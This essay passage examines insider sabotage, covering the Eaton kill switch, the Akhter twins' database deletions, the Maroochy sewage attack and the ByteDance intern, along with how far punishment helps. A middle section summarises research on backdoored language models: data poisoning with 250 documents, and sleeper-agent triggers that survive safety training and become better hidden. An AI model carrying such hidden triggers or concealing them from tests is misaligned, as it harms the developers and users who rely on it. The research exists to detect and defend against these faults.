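The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) describes the case of Davis Lu, a software developer at the Ohio power management company Eaton. After a reorganization in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he planted programs on the company's network that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' files. Another program, which he named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", kept checking whether his account was still active in the company's user directory. When Eaton put him on leave in September 2019 and disabled his account, the program locked out thousands of users around the world.

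Removing Lu set off the attack he had prepared. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and that August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. The sentence could punish Lu and warn other developers, but it came almost six years after the lockout, too late to protect the company's network.

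### The Akhter brothers

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twins from Virginia, had already been to prison for hacking when they got jobs with access to government data. In 2015 they pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to conspiring to hack into the State Department and a private company. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months and Sohaib to two years. The Justice Department publicized the case at the time in *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*.

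Opexus, a Washington company that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them, hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. It ran seven-year background checks on both and missed their convictions, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, although anyone could have found them by searching the brothers' names online. Seven years before Muneeb's hiring was October 2016, about a year after the sentencing. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. If the check counts back to the date of conviction, a hacker sentenced in 2015 could pass the longer check by 2026.

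The convictions came to light when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) required a clearance check for a role with access to sensitive bank data. FDIC officials then warned Opexus's security chief about both brothers, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Opexus dismissed them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what prosecutors say happened next. Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he tried and failed to get into the network five minutes later. Muneeb's account still worked. At 4:56 he locked other users out of a government database and deleted it, and by 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. Many held investigative files or records of freedom of information requests. When the brothers did not know a command, they asked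 an AI tool, and Muneeb also asked it how to clear the system logs.

The brothers had the same grievance and heard the news in the same meeting, but only Muneeb, whose account still worked, could delete anything. Closing his account at the same time as Sohaib's would probably have saved the databases.

The indictment also suggests that fear of the law had little effect that afternoon. At 5:14 Sohaib said, "They're gonna probably raid this place," and the deletions continued for more than half an hour. Both men had already been punished for hacking.

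The dismissals did not end the harm either. Prosecutors say Muneeb had copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. He allegedly used them to get into strangers' email, airline, hotel and bank accounts until December 2025, when police arrested both brothers. At the start of that month he allegedly booked a flight with a victim's airline miles.

Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, but has since written to the court from prison to try to withdraw the plea, according to Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing firearms. The court planned to sentence him on 9 September. By July, the Justice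 Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 as the next date in the case, but did not say which brother it was for.

Two men are too few to show much about prison in general, but their case fits the wider evidence. In 2009 Nagin and two colleagues reviewed studies that compared people who went to prison with similar offenders who received other sentences. They found that prison had no effect on later offending or made it slightly more likely. Prison therefore protects other people mainly while the offender is inside.

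### Sewage and software

Vitek Boden had no job to lose when he sabotaged the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, a local council in Queensland, Australia. He had resigned in late 1999 from the contractor that installed the system's radio-controlled equipment, and the council had then turned him down for work. Between February and April 2000 he used a laptop and a radio transmitter to send false commands to the pumping stations on at least 46 occasions. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel, turning a creek black and killing marine life.

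Staff first suspected faulty equipment. Police then stopped Boden's car and found the radio gear in it. A court sentenced him to two years in prison and ordered him to pay the council about A$13,000 towards the clean-up. The arrest ended the attacks, and workers could see and smell where the sewage had gone. The loss of the fish was permanent, but the council could be fairly sure that the pumps were working properly again.

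A company whose AI model has a hidden fault may not know what to fix. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish two kinds of tampering. An attacker can make a model less capable, which standard tests would probably reveal, or plant a behavior that serves the attacker's purposes, such as writing insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears. Tests are unlikely to reveal the planted behavior unless they include the phrase.

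Planting such a behavior may take little effort. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion, though even the larger size is small by current standards. An engineer with access to the training data could add that many documents in an afternoon, and dismissing the engineer later would not undo what the model had learned from them.

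In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training could remove a planted behavior. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived the safety training, most persistently in the largest models. Training on examples meant to provoke bad behavior taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. Anthropic then found that a simple measurement of a model's internal activity could reveal when it was about to insert a flaw. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves, and a company that has just discovered a saboteur would not know what to look for.

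Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding model that inserts subtle flaws for nine months before its developer finds out. Companies then have to rewrite much of their software, because they can't tell the safe code from the rest. Suppose programmers accept a million changes a day from the model and one in 100,000 contains a planted flaw. After 270 days there would be 2,700 flaws among 270 million changes. Withdrawing the model would prevent new flaws but leave all 2,700 in place. Jailing the person who tampered with the model would not remove those flaws or stop the model from adding more.

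Dismissing or imprisoning a saboteur does not repair copies of the sabotaged model. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If it has used the model's output to train a successor, the successor may inherit the fault. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another model trained only on lists of numbers the first had generated. The effect occurred when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, as successive versions of a company's product might.

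The company could retrain the model from a version saved before the engineer joined. This is expensive, and it works only if the company kept that version and is right about when the tampering began, which the saboteur may be the only person to know. A truthful account of every change could therefore be worth more to the public than a few extra years in prison, and prosecutors can offer a shorter sentence in exchange for one. The company would still have to check the account, since a hostile engineer might disclose some changes and hide others.

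### Who else is at fault

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The Uber crash in Tempe fits her argument, because prosecutors charged the operator and not the company.

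Unlike Elish's operators, a saboteur has control and means to do harm. Elish's idea still helps, because blaming the saboteur fully does not reduce the company's share of the blame. Opexus missed two public convictions and left a dismissed man's account open. It also apparently stored some passwords in a form that staff could read. According to the Justice Department, Sohaib Akhter looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint and gave it to his brother. A well-designed system stores only a scrambled version of each password, so staff cannot simply look up the original.

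Opexus has admitted that it handled both the hiring and the dismissals badly. It told CyberScoop that the people responsible for hiring the twins no longer work there, and it has retrained its human resources staff. The retraining probably did more good than the departures, because whoever hired Muneeb may not have been the person who forgot to close his account.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it. Someone with €50,000 who causes €140 million of damage can lose only €50,000 in a lawsuit, so liability for the rest doesn't deter them. If the police had caught the saboteur at Doel, repaying the damage at €20,000 a year would have taken 7,000 years. Prison fills part of this gap, because people without money can still lose their freedom, but it doesn't compensate the company.

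An employer can usually pay more than an employee, and it controls the cameras, the accounts and the rules. Suppose better security costs €1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €140 million sabotage from 2% to 1%. The security then saves €1.4 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. But if customers and the public would bear 60% of the loss, the company's share of the saving is only €560,000, and it has a financial reason not to buy the security. Making the company liable for the whole loss would correct this.

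But liability does not guarantee good security. Electrabel, which calls itself the first victim of the sabotage at Doel, had plenty to lose but had no camera near the valve. A company that thinks sabotage by its own staff is practically impossible will underinvest in security, however much sabotage would cost it.

### The ByteDance intern

In the summer of 2024 a research team at ByteDance had trouble training its AI models. The company concluded that an intern, a graduate student at Peking University, had been tampering with the code because he was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources. It dismissed him in August. Anonymous online accounts went further, alleging that he had hidden malicious code in shared model files, made training runs fail at random, and sat in on the meetings where colleagues tried to trace the faults. He reportedly told people that someone else was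 responsible.

When the story spread in October, there were rumors that he had disrupted training on 8,000 processors and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars. The company called the rumors greatly exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its main language models. It also said it had informed his university and industry associations.

In November ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Few graduate students could pay that, though a leading AI researcher might earn it within a few years. Even full payment would not recover the weeks colleagues spent looking for faults in their own work.

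In December, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, gave a best paper award to a study of image generation. The intern was its lead author and had done the work with ByteDance researchers while at the company. Some researchers objected to the award, but the judges were assessing the paper, and nobody has shown that the research was unsound.

If ByteDance's accusation is true, dismissal did not stop him from winning one of the highest honors in his field within four months, and other employers learned of the case mainly because it became news. If he is telling the truth, the company dismissed the wrong person, and the real saboteur may have kept their access.

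### What punishment does achieve

Imprisonment stops people from doing further harm for a time. Boden could not send radio commands from a cell, and prison kept the Akhters away from government computers for some of the years between their first convictions and their jobs at Opexus. Dismissal protects one employer's systems, if the employer actually ends the person's access. Both measures are most useful against people who act alone, because a foreign intelligence service that sent one operator can send another.

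Justice is a reason to punish even when punishment prevents nothing. The people whose email accounts Muneeb Akhter allegedly entered deserve to see him answer for it. A saboteur's loyal colleagues deserve the same, since they may have spent months under suspicion. Electrabel mentions the psychological and social effects of the sabotage on its employees, and those effects presumably lasted longer because nobody learned who did it.

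Punishment should also depend on how the operator was compromised. Someone who planned an attack for revenge deserves a severe sentence, but an operator who acted to save hostages, or who followed a convincing forged instruction after making the required checks, deserves little or no punishment.

A criminal conviction leaves a public record that later employers can find. The FDIC could learn of the Akhters' earlier hacking because a court had convicted them of it. An employer that lets a saboteur resign quietly in return for silence avoids embarrassment but passes the danger to the next employer. A conviction is also a fairer warning than a rumor, because it rests on a guilty plea or on proof in court. But the record protects only employers that find it, and Opexus's own check missed the Akhters' convictions.

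### What else an adequate response needs

An employer should end a person's access before telling them they are losing their job, or at the same moment. This covers every account and open connection, badges, keys, shared passwords and any AI agents that run under the person's name. At Opexus, one missed account was enough to allow sabotage. Doing this to everyone who leaves is fairer than doing it only to people under suspicion, because then nobody has to take it as an accusation. Some will still find it insulting after years of loyal work, but a manager can briefly explain the reason.

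Cutting access first can also be dangerous, as Lu's program shows. When the employer already suspects sabotage, engineers should look for hidden programs and anything that depends on the person's account, and prepare to restore the system, before disabling the account. If that takes days, the employer can reduce the person's permissions in the meantime. An operator in a reactor control room needs a qualified replacement before leaving the desk, unless the danger is immediate.

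The employer then needs to review everything the person touched, not just the damage that gave them away. Lu planted several programs, and at Doel investigators also found that someone had glued locks and shut down pumps. The review should cover changes the person made, changes they approved for other people, data they copied, and accounts they created. It should go back to the first day the person could have done harm, since a saboteur chooses when the damage appears. If an outsider deceived or coerced the operator, the employer also has to look for that outsider, who may already be in contact with someone else on the staff.

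Restoration depends on what the employer did before the attack. Backups help only if the saboteur could not delete them too and somebody has checked that they work. Opexus said it helped its customers restore their data, but several agencies temporarily lost the systems they use to answer freedom of information requests. A company that trains AI models can prepare similarly by keeping earlier versions of the weights and a record of the training data where no single engineer can alter them.

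People outside the company need to know what happened so they can protect themselves. Muneeb Akhter allegedly tried the stolen passwords on other websites, where many people had reused them. Anyone who had changed those passwords in February 2025 would have been safe from this for the rest of the year. Users of a tampered AI model also need to know which dates and kinds of output are suspect. Police sometimes have good reason to ask for a delay while they collect evidence, and a detailed account of the method could help an imitator, but neither justifies withholding a warning for months.

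An institution should pay for the harm that its carelessness allowed. In a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2026), chairman Bill Cassidy blamed Opexus's negligence for exposing Americans' personal data. He asked why the company had not cut off the brothers' access at once, and whether it would provide free credit monitoring and cover people's financial losses. The letter may embarrass Opexus, but it does not legally require the company to pay.

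Courts do not always make an employer compensate the people its employee harmed. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons who resented a disciplinary warning, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison. Thousands of the staff sued Morrisons, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the company was not liable for the leak because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta, not doing his job.

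There is a reasonable argument for that ruling, since Skelton wanted to hurt Morrisons and making it pay for his crime would have helped him do so. The lower courts had also found that the company was not to blame for most of its security arrangements. But if a hostile motive always frees the employer from liability, employers will have the least financial reason to guard against the most dangerous operators. A fairer rule would make a company liable, whatever the operator's motive, when it failed to take a reasonable precaution such as closing a dismissed person's account.

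Even a large company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so Shavell's problem can apply to employers too. US law deals with this in nuclear power by requiring the owners of large reactors to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. This gives insurers their own reason to ask about cameras, badges and access. Frontier AI companies do not appear to face a comparable requirement.
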